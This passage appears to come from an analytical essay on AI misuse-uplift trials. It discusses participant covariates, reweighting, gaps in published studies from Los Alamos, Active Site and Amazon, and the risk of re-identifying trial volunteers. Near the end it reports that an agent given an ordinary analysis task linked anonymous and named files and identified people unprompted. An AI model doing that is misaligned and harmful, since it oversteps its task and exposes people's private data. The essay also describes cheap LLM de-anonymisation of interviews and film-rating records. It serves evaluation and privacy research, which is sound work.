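Participants' persistence could raise or lower uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, one of five people without AI and three of five with it completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. Ten people are too few to prove anything,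 and an expert helped those who got stuck, but people who keep trying may eventually succeed without AI. However, an AI that gets people past the early obstacles may be most helpful to those who then carry on for weeks.

An analyst can infer something about attackers' persistence even without data, because someone who gives up early never becomes dangerous. Persistence is harder to measure in volunteers, because access to the AI may affect who keeps coming, which makes attendance an unsuitable measure. The team would need to give volunteers a questionnaire or a tedious task before the trial starts.

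Reweighting can't adjust for time, money and equipment when these are the same for every participant. Active Site, for example, gave all its volunteers the same inventory of materials and barred them from studying the tasks at home. The team can only describe such conditions precisely, so that an analyst can judge how much an attacker's conditions would differ. To learn how the conditions affect results, researchers would have to vary them. The Los Alamos team suggests making a task harder by limiting the time or supplying incomplete materials, and a larger trial could assign such restrictions at random.

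Whether participants work alone or in a group is a similar case. The Los Alamos team had its participants work separately because it was concerned with lone attackers, and it notes that uplift in groups matters for other threats. Results for individuals don't show how three people would divide the work or catch each other's mistakes. A trial of groups would randomise whole teams, and its covariates would include team size and the experience of the most skilled member.

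### Age, sex and ethnicity

There is no obvious reason why an AI should help a man more than a woman with the same experience and skill at using AI. Sex is among the easiest facts to find out about an attacker, and volunteers do differ from attackers on it. In the Active Site trial, 83 participants were women, 65 were men and five had no entry, while violent extremists are overwhelmingly men. But if nine in ten attackers are men and sex has no bearing on success, weighting by sex would widen the margin of error by about 36%.

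The case for recording age is stronger, since younger people may use AI differently, but a direct measure of AI proficiency captures most of that difference. The case for recording ethnicity is the weakest. An analyst who weighted by it would have to make a claim about attackers' ethnicity and would learn nothing about uplift. If the concern is that chatbots help people who read English poorly, the team can test participants' English.

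There is a case for recording age, sex and ethnicity. A one-way table for each, with totals for each arm, would let readers check the randomisation and see whom the team recruited. These characteristics don't belong in the cell table, where they would also make participants easier to identify.

| Characteristic | Could it change uplift? | Do volunteers differ from attackers? | What do we know about attackers? | Form of release |
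|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experience | Yes | Yes, by design | Something, from case histories | Cell table |
| AI proficiency | Yes | Probably | Almost nothing | Cell table |
| Education and field | Mostly through knowledge | Yes | Often recorded, with gaps | Cell table |
| Reasoning ability | Yes, in percentage points | Unclear | Nothing direct | Separate cell table |
| Persistence | Yes, in either direction | Probably | Inference only | Separate cell table |
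| Time, money, equipment | Yes | Yes | Varies by case | Description of the trial |
| Alone or in a group | Yes | Yes | Often recorded | Description of the trial |
| Age | Mostly through AI proficiency | Probably | Often recorded | Totals per arm |
| Sex, ethnicity | No obvious reason | Sex does | Sex is usually recorded | Totals per arm |

A separate cell table would cross reasoning or persistence with domain experience alone, which keeps the groups large enough to be useful. Analysts couldn't weight by all five characteristics at once, but a trial with 150 people would be too small for that anyway.

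### What practitioners recommend

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard covers only tests without human participants, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. Several interviewees recommended collecting participants' education, previous chemical or biological background, AI experience, and cognitive or behavioural features. The paper also recommends that teams explain how they defined a "novice" and recruited the sample, and it warns against relying on a developer's own employees, who may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers.

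The Los Alamos team thinks that a truly representative sample is "probably impossible" and recommends recording individual-level demographics as far as ethics review allows. The aim is to understand how different people use AI, and the team says explicitly that it is not trying to show that uplift occurs in one population but not another.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a longer list, which includes age, education, experience, earlier use of AI tools, AI literacy, attitudes to AI, self-efficacy, motivation, and both self-rated and tested competence in the subject. AI literacy and domain expertise are expected to influence the size of the effect most. The guidelines also recommend that teams deposit de-identified participant-level data in public repositories. However, they cover AI trials in any field, and nobody has yet tested whether following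 them improves research.

The guidelines and McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees both name education, domain background and AI experience, which gives some support to the choice above. The interviewees wanted the data partly to control for confounding, while the practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' interviews discussed reweighting as a way to correct for unbalanced arms or dropout. A team could collect everything on both lists and publish a thorough description of its sample, but still leave outsiders unable to reweight the result because it didn't report results by group.

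### Measuring before access begins

Under the guidelines, teams should collect this information before randomisation, because collecting it later introduces bias. In an invented example, each arm of a trial has 20 people with low AI skill, of whom 10% succeed, and 20 with high AI skill, of whom 50% succeed. The AI makes no difference to anyone's chance of success. But the team measures AI skill after a week, by which time practice has moved ten of the low-skill people in the AI arm into the high-skill group.

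| Measured after a week | Control arm | AI arm | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI skill | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0 points |
| High AI skill | 10 of 20 (50%) | 11 of 30 (37%) | −13 points |

An analyst who assumes that all attackers have high AI skill would conclude that the AI reduces their performance by 13 points. Randomisation made the two arms comparable overall, but because AI skill was measured late, participants in the same skill group are not comparable across arms.

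Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth of 39 sessions, when the AI arm had already been using the models for several days. By then, participants' answers about their confidence or skill with AI might have changed, though not their answers about schooling. Between the second and the eighth week, people in the control arm came to believe more strongly that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI arm became less convinced that it did. A survey of attitudes at the end would therefore have measured an effect of the trial.

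Late measurement also misses people who drop out. Sex and education are missing for five of Active Site's 153 participants, but for none of the 128 who met the attendance rule, which suggests that the five left before the survey. Active Site counts them as failures in its main analysis, but an outsider can't assign them to a weighting cell. If the survey had been given at the end of the trial, data would probably have been missing for more participants, mostly those who lacked time or persistence.

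For the same reason, how much someone uses the AI during the trial isn't a covariate. Use in the AI arm ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of text) per person. A heavy user may be skilled or stuck, and nobody knows which members of the control arm would have been heavy users.

Measuring experience before randomisation also lets a team randomise within each level of it, as the guidelines recommend for AI literacy and domain expertise. Active Site randomised separately only within its morning and afternoon sessions. By chance, three people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree were assigned to the control arm and 12 to the AI arm. A split of seven and eight would have made the margin of error for that group about a fifth smaller.

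### Using the same scales

Single trials are so small that analysts will often want to combine several, which works only if the trials use the same definitions of participant characteristics. Paskov and colleagues find that the field lacks shared, validated measuring instruments and that research teams keep reinventing their methods.

For example, the Los Alamos pilot recruited people with no laboratory experience, while the Active Site trial used its two-week limit on practice and its 30-point scale of biology experience. The Los Alamos participants would probably have met Active Site's rule, but their scores on its scale can't be inferred, since a person can know some biology without having entered a laboratory. Nor can an analyst tell from a total score of 5 whether an Active Site volunteer had ever held a pipette. An analyst who wants a cell for "no laboratory experience" can therefore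 fill it from the Los Alamos pilot but not from the Active Site trial.

Teams could avoid this by adding a few questions in ordinary units to their preferred scale. These could cover days of hands-on laboratory work, highest qualification and field, and hours of AI use per week. Teams could also publish the answers to individual questions instead of only a total, so that others could regroup them. AI proficiency needs a short practical test as well. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that the same people would be more familiar with AI six months later, so "uses AI weekly" may describe a more capable person in one year's trial than in the previous year's.

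### What records of attackers contain

One of the best-known datasets of violent extremists is Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States, maintained by the START research consortium at the University of Maryland. It covers education, work history and group membership, among many other things. Its compilers rely on public sources such as court documents and news reports, so a field stays blank if no reporter or prosecutor mentioned the fact.

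Missing data can change an estimate greatly. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, in *Why Are There So Many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), gathered records of 404 members of violent Islamist groups and found 78 engineers. That is 44% of the 178 people whose subject of study they could determine, but only 19% of the whole sample. The other 226 either had no higher education or left no record of what they had studied. An analyst who needs the share of attackers with technical training can defend almost any figure from 19% to 44%, or a higher one if many of those with no recorded subject were engineers.

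These datasets also mostly describe people who used guns and bombs. Only a few detailed case studies cover chemical and biological attacks, though they tend to record training and group size fairly well. The graduates who led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme worked within a large and wealthy organisation, while the researcher suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters apparently acted alone. A nurse directed the Rajneeshee commune's contamination of salad bars in Oregon in 1984, which made 751 people ill. These cases show that attackers vary, but three are too few to estimate the share of attackers with each characteristic. Such case studies also overrepresent people who got far enough to attract attention, and these three contain nothing on AI proficiency because they predate modern chatbots.

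An analyst can still use a covariate whose distribution among attackers is unknown. In the invented trial that introduced reweighting, the uplift was 5 points for people without laboratory experience and 25 points for people with some. If a share $s$ of attackers has experience, the uplift is $5 + 20s$ points. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if the uplift exceeded 15 points. The decision then depends only on whether more than half of attackers have experience, which experts may be able to answer even if they can't name a share. If nobody will answer, the uplift still lies between 5 and 25 points. The same calculation works for AI proficiency, so proficiency belongs in the cell table even though records of attackers contain almost nothing about it.

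### Intent

No such calculation is possible for the wish to kill people, because no volunteer has it, or none that a trial could identify. McCaslin and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit terrorists directly and have to decide which of the terrorists' features to reproduce. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that stand-ins differ systematically from real adversaries in their motivations, incentives and constraints.

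Researchers can imitate part of the motivation with money. McCaslin and colleagues suggest hourly pay plus bonuses for reaching milestones. The Los Alamos team warns that payment may attract people who care mainly about the money, and that ethical rules forbid coercively large sums. Even if a bonus makes participants work harder, it doesn't make them willing to risk infection or prison.

It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Attackers might gain less from an AI than equally skilled volunteers, because they would hesitate to type revealing questions into a service that keeps records. They might instead gain more, because the AI takes the place of a human expert, who is even riskier for them to ask. A team could survey volunteers about risk-taking, but their answers would concern risks they never have to run. Even with complete participant-level records, an analyst who reweights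 by experience, education and AI proficiency therefore has to assume that, within each cell, people who want to do harm gain as much from the AI as people who don't.

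## What published uplift studies disclose

None of the three misuse trials in the table below provides a cell table or the participant-level records an outsider would need to build one. But two of the three teams asked participants about their education, experience of the subject and earlier use of AI, the characteristics an analyst needs most.

Amazon ran the largest of the three with researchers from Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports how 527 people wrote attack plans with or without help from an unreleased model. The other two are the Active Site trial and the pilot at Los Alamos. For contrast, the table also includes a trial unrelated to misuse, from *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, in which Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI agent speeds up checking whether a published paper's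 results can be reproduced.

| Study | Sample | Covariates recorded | Covariates published | Crossed with outcomes? | Records available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon threshold study | 527 novices | Age, citizenship, affiliations, degree status, coursework, AI experience | Eligibility limits only | No | None mentioned |
| Active Site trial | 153 novices | Age, sex, ethnicity, education, field, biology experience, AI experience, attitudes to AI, self-efficacy, perfectionism, reasoning | Nearly all, one at a time | Only as odds ratios, for cell culture | None listed in the data statement |
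| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | Lack of laboratory experience | The same | No, all ten are alike | Each person's results, without covariates |
| Reproducibility study | 5 data scientists | Degree and relevant experience | The same | No, all five are alike | Code, data and logs |

### Results without participant characteristics

For the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* includes a grid with one row per participant. Each row shows a pass or fail for each of the three days of both attempts and for a final chemical test for the protein that the bacteria were meant to produce, so readers can apply their own definition of success. The text gives the number of people who completed all three days, which was three of five without AI and four of five with it. But the methods section defines success as detecting the protein, and in each arm the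 test found none in one of those people's samples. By that definition, two of five succeeded without AI and three of five with it. The uplift is 20 percentage points under both definitions, but the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it rises from 1.33 to 1.5.

The grid has no column that describes the participants. All ten lacked laboratory experience, so they form a single group and reweighting cannot change the result. Los Alamos employs both physicists and office staff, and an analyst who expects attackers to have scientific training would want to know which participants had such training and whether they succeeded. The team urges others to record individual demographics, but its own paper includes none.

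Nadgir and colleagues disclosed much more, but their result is just as impossible to reweight. Their five participants, all co-authors of the paper, each tried to reproduce results from ten papers, five with the AI agent and five without. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long. The true factor is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit, while none of the sessions with it did. An outsider could use the published data to try a statistical method that treats those five sessions as unfinished. However, all five participants had a master's degree in data science and experience with such work, so the data contain no information about people without that background. Nadgir and colleagues concede that the sample was too small to seriously examine whether the effect varies.

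### Participant characteristics without results

Hong and colleagues publish far more about their volunteers than the other teams in the table. Their tables give each characteristic by arm, both for all volunteers and for the 128 who met the attendance rule, so a reader can check whether randomisation produced similar arms. The tables also show that the 30-point scale of biology experience adds up five scores of at most 6 points, one for each type of laboratory task. About half of the average volunteer's total came from handling small volumes of liquid, and the average score for producing viruses was 0.2 or less. An attacker who scored 15 would need experience in at least three of the five tasks, and so would differ from the volunteers in the kind of experience as well as the amount.

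None of these tables includes outcomes. Readers can learn that 15 participants had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, but not how many of those 15 succeeded at cell culture or any other task.

Two of the covariates have further problems. Hong and colleagues gave their test of nonverbal reasoning at the end of the trial, and only 127 people took it, so most of those who left early have no score. Those who took it averaged about 115, which is about one standard deviation above the general population's average of 100. Hong and colleagues also tested whether AI experience changed the uplift, but their tables of baseline characteristics contain only a score for attitudes to AI (how useful and how easy to use people find it), so a reader can't tell how much experience one standard deviation represents.

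The summaries also give different figures for the share of volunteers from science, technology, engineering or mathematics: 82% in the text and 88% (134 of 153) in the table. The difference may come from classifying the same answers in two ways, which anyone with the records could check quickly.

The paper's data statement links to the statistical analysis plan and an appendix to the preregistration. A separate statement links to a public repository of analysis code, with instructions for reproducing the analyses. Neither statement mentions participant-level records. The code should still show how the team turned survey answers into model variables, which outsiders need to know to use the published coefficients for reweighting. The only figures for individuals in the paper are in a chart of each person's total AI use, which isn't a covariate.

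Amazon's team also collected suitable information but published only who was eligible. It invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered and completed a survey about their degree, their courses in the relevant science and their experience with language models. Staff then checked every registrant by hand. When they formed the groups, they tried to give each one the same mix of AI experience, so they must have had that information for every participant before the trial began. The paper doesn't report how many participants had much AI experience or little, or how either group performed. (The group sizes in its results table add up to 531, four more than the 527 in the text.)

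With so many participants, a cell table would have been practical. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with three groups for each. One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Dividing each group by two levels of coursework and two levels of AI experience would give 48 cells with about 11 people each. The outcomes are experts' ratings, so each cell would need a count, an average rating and a standard deviation.

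Such a table would help check one of the study's main conclusions. The team found material uplift only for radiological attacks and infers that uplift depends on the type of weapon. However, it assigned people to the four weapon types according to what they knew. Everyone in the radiological groups had taken a college-level course that covered radiation, while the nuclear groups had no minimum requirement. The four results therefore come from different people as well as different tasks. If the radiological participants also had more AI experience, some of the difference in uplift might disappear once an analyst reweighted the participants for each weapon type to the same mix of AI experience.

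No release of data could extend the results to trained attackers, because the team excluded anyone with a relevant degree. One of its reasons is that experts can already plan attacks without AI, so including them would inflate the measured effect. This reason is weak in a trial with a control group, because experts' existing ability would raise scores in both arms and the comparison between them would remove it. The team's other reason is stronger. Developers' safety policies mostly cover whether a model gives dangerous abilities to people who lack them, and experts already have them. But an outside analyst may want to know how much AI helps experts.

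Participant records also couldn't correct the comparison within the third group. These 178 people revised their plans with the model on the second day, and nobody revised a plan without it, so any improvement could come partly from four more hours of work.

### Projecting the result to more experienced people

The only link between covariates and outcomes in the Active Site paper is the table of odds ratios for cell culture, with its figures of 1.21 (control arm) and 0.82 (AI arm) per standard deviation of biology experience. An analyst can carry the projection from one standard deviation above average, where the uplift was between 4 and 5 points, to two. If $o$ is the odds of success for an average volunteer and $r$ is the odds ratio, someone $k$ standard deviations above average succeeds with probability

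$$p(k) = \frac{o\,r^k}{1 + o\,r^k}$$

In the control arm, 42 people succeeded and 34 failed, so the odds of success, $o$, are 42/34, or 1.24. For someone two standard deviations above average, the odds are 1.24 × 1.21² = 1.81, a probability of 64%. In the AI arm, 53 people succeeded and 24 failed, so $o$ is 53/24, or 2.21. For someone two standard deviations above average, the odds are 2.21 × 0.82² = 1.48, a probability of 60%.

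| Biology experience | Score out of 30 | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | about 5 | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 points |
| One standard deviation above | about 9 | 59.9% | 64.4% | +4.5 points |
| Two standard deviations above | about 14 | 64.4% | 59.8% | −4.6 points |

The data are far too uncertain to support the last row's estimate that AI slightly hinders people with a fair amount of laboratory experience. The estimated ratio between the two odds ratios is 0.68, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.36. If the control arm's projected 64% is right, 27% of these more experienced people would succeed with AI at the lower end of the interval, an uplift of −37 points, and 86% would succeed at the upper end, an uplift of +21 points.

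The top of that range is still too low because the control arm's odds ratio and both starting rates are also uncertain. A rough calculation that includes all these uncertainties gives a margin of error of about 36 points, or an interval from −41 to +31 points.

The projection also depends on several approximations. It treats the average volunteer's chances as equal to the arm's overall success rate. It also assumes that each standard deviation changes the odds by the same factor, although at most about two dozen volunteers scored above 10 and the projection goes up to 14. The standard deviation is an awkward unit here because it is about as large as the average, so one standard deviation below average is a score of roughly zero, and nobody can be two below. Because each covariate has a separate model, the odds ratios for experience may include some of the effect of age or reasoning.

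The same method gives a similar result for AI experience. Each additional standard deviation of AI experience multiplied the odds by 1.35 in the control arm and by 0.78 in the AI arm. For someone one standard deviation above average, the projected uplift is about 1 point. With the control arm's figure held fixed, the interval for the interaction corresponds to an uplift of between −17 and +15 points. These estimates suggest that practised users gain less from AI, contrary to a common expectation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The four hours of AI training that everyone received may also have reduced the differences between practised and unpractised users.

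A cell table would have let an analyst use the actual results of the two dozen people who scored above 10, instead of assuming that the odds change at a steady rate. It would not have made these estimates much more precise. If those people were evenly divided between the arms, the margin of error for their uplift would be about 39 percentage points.

### Earlier and smaller studies

The practice of reporting results by expertise goes back to one of the first large trials. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biology experts and 50 students answer questions about making a biological threat. OpenAI reported the two groups separately. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. An analyst who thinks that one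 attacker in ten is an expert can therefore calculate an uplift of 0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.31 points, compared with 0.57 for the sample as a whole. This is reweighting with a single covariate, and it needs only two numbers from the trial. (A standard error would need two more.)

In the same month, the research organisation RAND published a trial in which teams planned a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned whole teams to work with or without a language model, and experts scored each team's plan. To reweight this result, an outsider would need characteristics of the teams, since members were not scored individually. Dividing the 15 teams by even one characteristic would leave very few in each cell.

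Amazon's team compares its own study with these two and eight others. The table below gives the team's figures for the trials by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, and for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of 57 novices by Scale AI and SecureBio.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant uplift (P = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction |
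| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts in three arms | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, laboratory work, 2025 | 8 | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models, 2025 | 8 to 10 per arm | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 novices | Accuracy 4.16 times as high |

The paper's comparison table covers sample size, design, statistical methods, findings and models. It has no column for participants' characteristics or access to data, although the team presents its framework as a way to make such studies comparable. The paper is also inconsistent about OpenAI's study, which is a reason not to rely on summaries. The table correctly describes the study as a randomised trial, but the discussion of earlier work groups it with assessments that had no control group or randomisation.

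Anthropic's trial of the Claude 4 models is the most interesting to reweight because it found a large effect, and an analyst would want to know which participants accounted for it. But each arm had only 8 to 10 people, so splitting each arm in half by even one covariate would leave four or five per group. Amazon's comparison lists only ratios for this trial, without a statistical test. Anthropic has since replaced these models several times, so the trial's results are weak evidence about current ones.

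The comparison includes only one trial by OpenAI, from 2024, and none by Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Hong and colleagues do cite the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) among the few sources on hands-on laboratory studies. They say such studies are rare and that the existing ones had at most ten participants, were short, or both.

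Developers' reports are incomplete in other respects too. According to Amazon's team, McCaslin and colleagues found that no developer's report fully met their standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Participants' privacy can't explain these omissions, because those tests have no human participants.

### Studies that stay unpublished

Some uplift studies are never published. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND working paper released in March 2026, draws on interviews with 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. Working papers don't require formal peer review. The practitioners discussed 16 different studies, of which nine had been published and four were under review. They did not expect the other three to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

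These counts probably understate how much remains hidden. Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 people, and only one of the 16 who agreed to talk worked for an AI company, which they suspect is because companies limit disclosure. An employee who can't discuss a study would not have added it to the list. But some of the four studies under review may have been published since. One interviewee was working on a cybersecurity study and worried about whether its test environments were realistic enough, but the paper doesn't identify the study or report its results.

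Even the published studies often omit important details of their methods, sometimes for security reasons. Seven of the 16 studies dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse, where those reasons are strongest.

Combining the public trials can give a biased picture of uplift if the decision to publish depends on the result. Teams that find a lot of uplift may hesitate to publish because the details could show which tasks AI makes easier, while teams that find little have an easy case for publishing. Outsiders cannot check whether this has happened. Even a perfect cell table from every published study would cover only the models and tasks that developers and funders were willing to discuss.

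### Whether small trials are worth disclosing

A research team could object that its trial is too small for any of this to matter. The 36-point margin in the projection above supports that objection, as does the typical size of these trials. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. If a table consists mostly of noise, a team may reasonably doubt that it is worth the effort. The team may also worry about how people will use the table. Someone who wanted to play down the risk could quote the −5 points for experienced people without the interval, and someone else could search a table with many cells for the combination with the largest uplift.

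Part of this objection applies equally to the main result. The Active Site trial was also too small to settle whether AI helps people complete the core sequence, and Hong and colleagues rightly published that result anyway, with its interval. A reweighted estimate with an interval from −41 to +31 points is informative in the same way. A developer can see from the wide interval that the trial provides no reassurance about experienced attackers, whereas readers might mistake a headline result of "no significant difference" for reassurance.

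The other reply is that analysts could pool comparable trials. Suppose several teams repeated the Active Site trial with 153 people each, and the estimate for biology experience stayed at 0.68.

| Trials pooled | Participants | Interval for the ratio | Margin of error in the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 0.34–1.36 | 36 points |
| 4 | 612 | 0.48–0.96 | 18 points |
| 7 | 1,071 | 0.52–0.88 | 14 points |

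With four trials, the interval would just exclude 1, the value at which experience makes no difference. Because the estimate would vary by chance, researchers would need about seven trials for an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.68. A field that keeps running trials could reach that number, though it would take a lot of laboratory work. The six biology studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews would total about 660 participants if each were of median size.

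An analyst could pool trials without participant records if every team published the same interaction with its standard error. The analyst would then average the estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. But estimates expressed per standard deviation aren't directly comparable, because the size of a standard deviation depends on who was recruited. One standard deviation of biology experience is less than 5 points among Active Site's novices, and it would be much larger in a trial that recruited both novices and trained biologists. Cell tables avoid this problem if the teams use the same categories.

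An analyst combining the trials also has to calculate the uplift within each one before pooling the results. Suppose half of all people succeed at an easy task and a tenth succeed at a hard one, with or without AI. The easy-task trial puts 40 people in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm, and the hard-task trial does the reverse. Adding up the tables gives 21 successes out of 50 with AI and 9 out of 50 without. This apparent uplift of 24 points comes entirely from the mix of tasks, since the uplift within each trial is zero. Amazon's study also has unequal groups. For each type of attack, it compares roughly 45 people who planned with the model from the start to about 90 who planned without it.

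The trials so far are too different for a pooled estimate of uplift to mean much. The Los Alamos participants used OpenAI's o1 to produce a protein in bacteria, Active Site's used several later models to work towards a virus, and Amazon's wrote plans that nobody carried out. Pooling results on a narrower question, such as whether experienced people gain more or less than beginners, would make more sense, because analysts can compare the two groups within each trial on that trial's own scale. If the results agree across tasks and models, analysts will have some basis for choosing effect modifiers. Otherwise, they will know not to assume that a pattern found in one task holds in another.

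The Los Alamos team argues that formal hypothesis tests don't suit uplift studies because people's aptitude, temperament and motivation vary too much. It prefers rich descriptions of what participants did at each step. It also suggests that a consortium could run one or more large studies to find out where uplift occurs, then turn the findings into cheaper tests that need no volunteers. Rejecting hypothesis tests entirely goes too far, since a developer deciding whether to release a model needs some estimate of the effect's size. But if the value of a small study lies in its detail, its team has more reason to publish participants' characteristics, which are part of that detail.

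To limit misuse of noisy tables, analysts can state their assumptions about the attackers before they see the results and report an interval with every estimate. A cell table contains everything needed to calculate that interval, so readers can check a quotation they suspect is selective.

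## The risk of identifying participants

A cell table contains no names, but a reader who knows something about a participant may be able to find that person's cell and learn how they did. Linking nameless data to a person is called re-identification. It relies on quasi-identifiers, which are characteristics such as age, sex and field of study that can single someone out in combination.

A characteristic is a quasi-identifier only if somebody outside the research team could know it. A volunteer's age and degree can be quasi-identifiers because their college classmates would know both. Active Site's chart of each person's total AI use distinguishes participants well, but hardly anyone could tell which bar belongs to whom.

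### How few facts single a person out

In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that postal code, sex and date of birth are enough to identify about 87% of people in the United States (cited in *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li's 2026 study of re-identification by AI systems). Philippe Golle later repeated the calculation with newer census data and got 63%. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated that 15 demographic characteristics would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Samples are often defended as safe to publish because a matching record might belong to someone else. The 2019 paper weakens that defence, because its model estimates how likely a match is to be right even when most of the population is missing from the data.

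A table with three or four yes-or-no characteristics reveals far less than a date of birth, and the risk depends on who is trying to identify the participants. *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* (2012) simulates an attempt by a stranger, who has to match the released records against the whole population they came from, which can be large. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (2024) reports that the Pittsburgh area has 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49, including about 70,000 women aged 25 to 29, of whom 6,500 are Black. A stranger who knew only a participant's age group, sex and ethnicity would still have thousands of candidates.

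A participant in the Active Site trial who was trying to identify someone else in the data would have at most 152 candidates. The two arms worked in separate rooms, and each arm was split into morning and afternoon sessions. If the four groups were equal, each person spent eight weeks alongside about 37 others. The organisers gave everyone a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf", but people who share a laboratory for 39 sessions get to know each other. Friends and flatmates may also know that someone took part, because a daily four-hour absence is hard to hide.

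### Re-identification with language models

Research from 2026 shows that language models have made re-identification cheap, especially for text. In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. An AI with web search matched six of these interviews to specific publications, including theses with a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

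In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used a different method to identify nine of 33 scientists from the same interviews. They also identified 226 of 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News after removing direct identifiers from their profiles, at $1 to $4 per profile. These users were easier to identify than most because all of them had linked to their LinkedIn pages.

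Most people in the interviews were harder to find. Wen and Li verified matches for 43 of the 1,250 interviews, or 3.4%. But removing names did little to protect the people who were identifiable. To test this with known answers, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people. They then masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews where AI systems had correctly identified the person. At least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of that sample.

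An uplift trial produces a lot of text that could identify participants. Active Site stored chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks, in which participants may have mentioned their courses or home towns. These would be much riskier to publish than a cell table, and outsiders don't need them to reweight the results.

Participant-level records are more like the film ratings that Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave AI agents a few ratings by one Netflix user, with some of the scores and dates altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records belonged to that user. From two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for an older statistical method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, the agents and the older method all succeeded at least 97% of the time. Detailed records were therefore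 already easy to match before language models, but someone had to design a matching method, which was unnecessary with the agents.

An agent may also identify people when nobody has asked it to. In a separate test, Ko and colleagues gave agents an anonymous file and a file with names, and framed the task as ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 linked the two files and identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An outside analyst who gave an agent the trial's records along with other files could therefore learn participants' identities by accident.

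### Group sizes in a trial of 153 people

The usual protection for tables is a minimum cell size. A dataset is *k*-anonymous if everyone in it shares their combination of quasi-identifiers with at least *k* − 1 others. Someone who knows a participant's characteristics then has at most a one in *k* chance of picking the right record.

The European Medicines Agency, which publishes clinical reports from drug companies, recommends that this chance should not exceed 0.09. People usually translate this into a minimum group size of 11, although one in 11 is 0.091, so strictly meeting the limit requires 12. The US agency that runs Medicare similarly forbids users of its data to publish counts from 1 to 10. Both agencies wrote their rules for patient data, so a team running an uplift trial could choose another number. But an ethics board is likely to know these rules and ask about them.

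For a trial the size of Active Site's, the average group falls below 11 very quickly.

| Characteristics in the table | Groups in both arms | Average group size |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each yes or no | 8 | 19.1 |
| Three, each yes or no | 16 | 9.6 |
| Four, each yes or no | 32 | 4.8 |
| Four, two of them with three levels | 72 | 2.1 |

Even if participants were spread evenly, which they never are, 153 people would fill only 13 groups of 11, enough for six cells in each of two arms. About two dozen Active Site volunteers scored above 10 for biology experience, or about 12 per arm. Dividing them by high and low AI skill would leave about six per cell. A table with just two yes-or-no characteristics would therefore break the rule in the cells that an analyst worried about experienced attackers needs most.

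The rule is easier to meet if the reader doesn't know who had access to AI, because both arms of a cell then form one group. Three yes-or-no characteristics then leave an average of 19 people in each group. This protects participants from an employer who doesn't know which arm they were in, but not from other participants who do.

Large groups don't always keep results private either. An entry of "0 of 12" meets the minimum but shows that all 12 failed. Rare successes are a bigger problem. If a table divided the nine people who completed Active Site's core sequence by three yes-or-no characteristics, nearly every entry would be zero, one or two, and the table would effectively list individuals and their backgrounds. A participant who reads "1 of 10" and remembers that eight of the ten gave up early can narrow the success to two people.

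Tables that are harmless separately can also reveal something together. In one ethnic category, Hong and colleagues list one control-arm participant in their table of all volunteers and none in their table of those who met the attendance rule. Anyone who compares the two learns that this person left early or missed too many sessions. The disclosure is minor, but if both tables had included results, the same subtraction would have revealed how the person did. (A service that answers analysts' queries has the same weakness if someone can subtract one answer from another.)

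### The conflict between weight and anonymity

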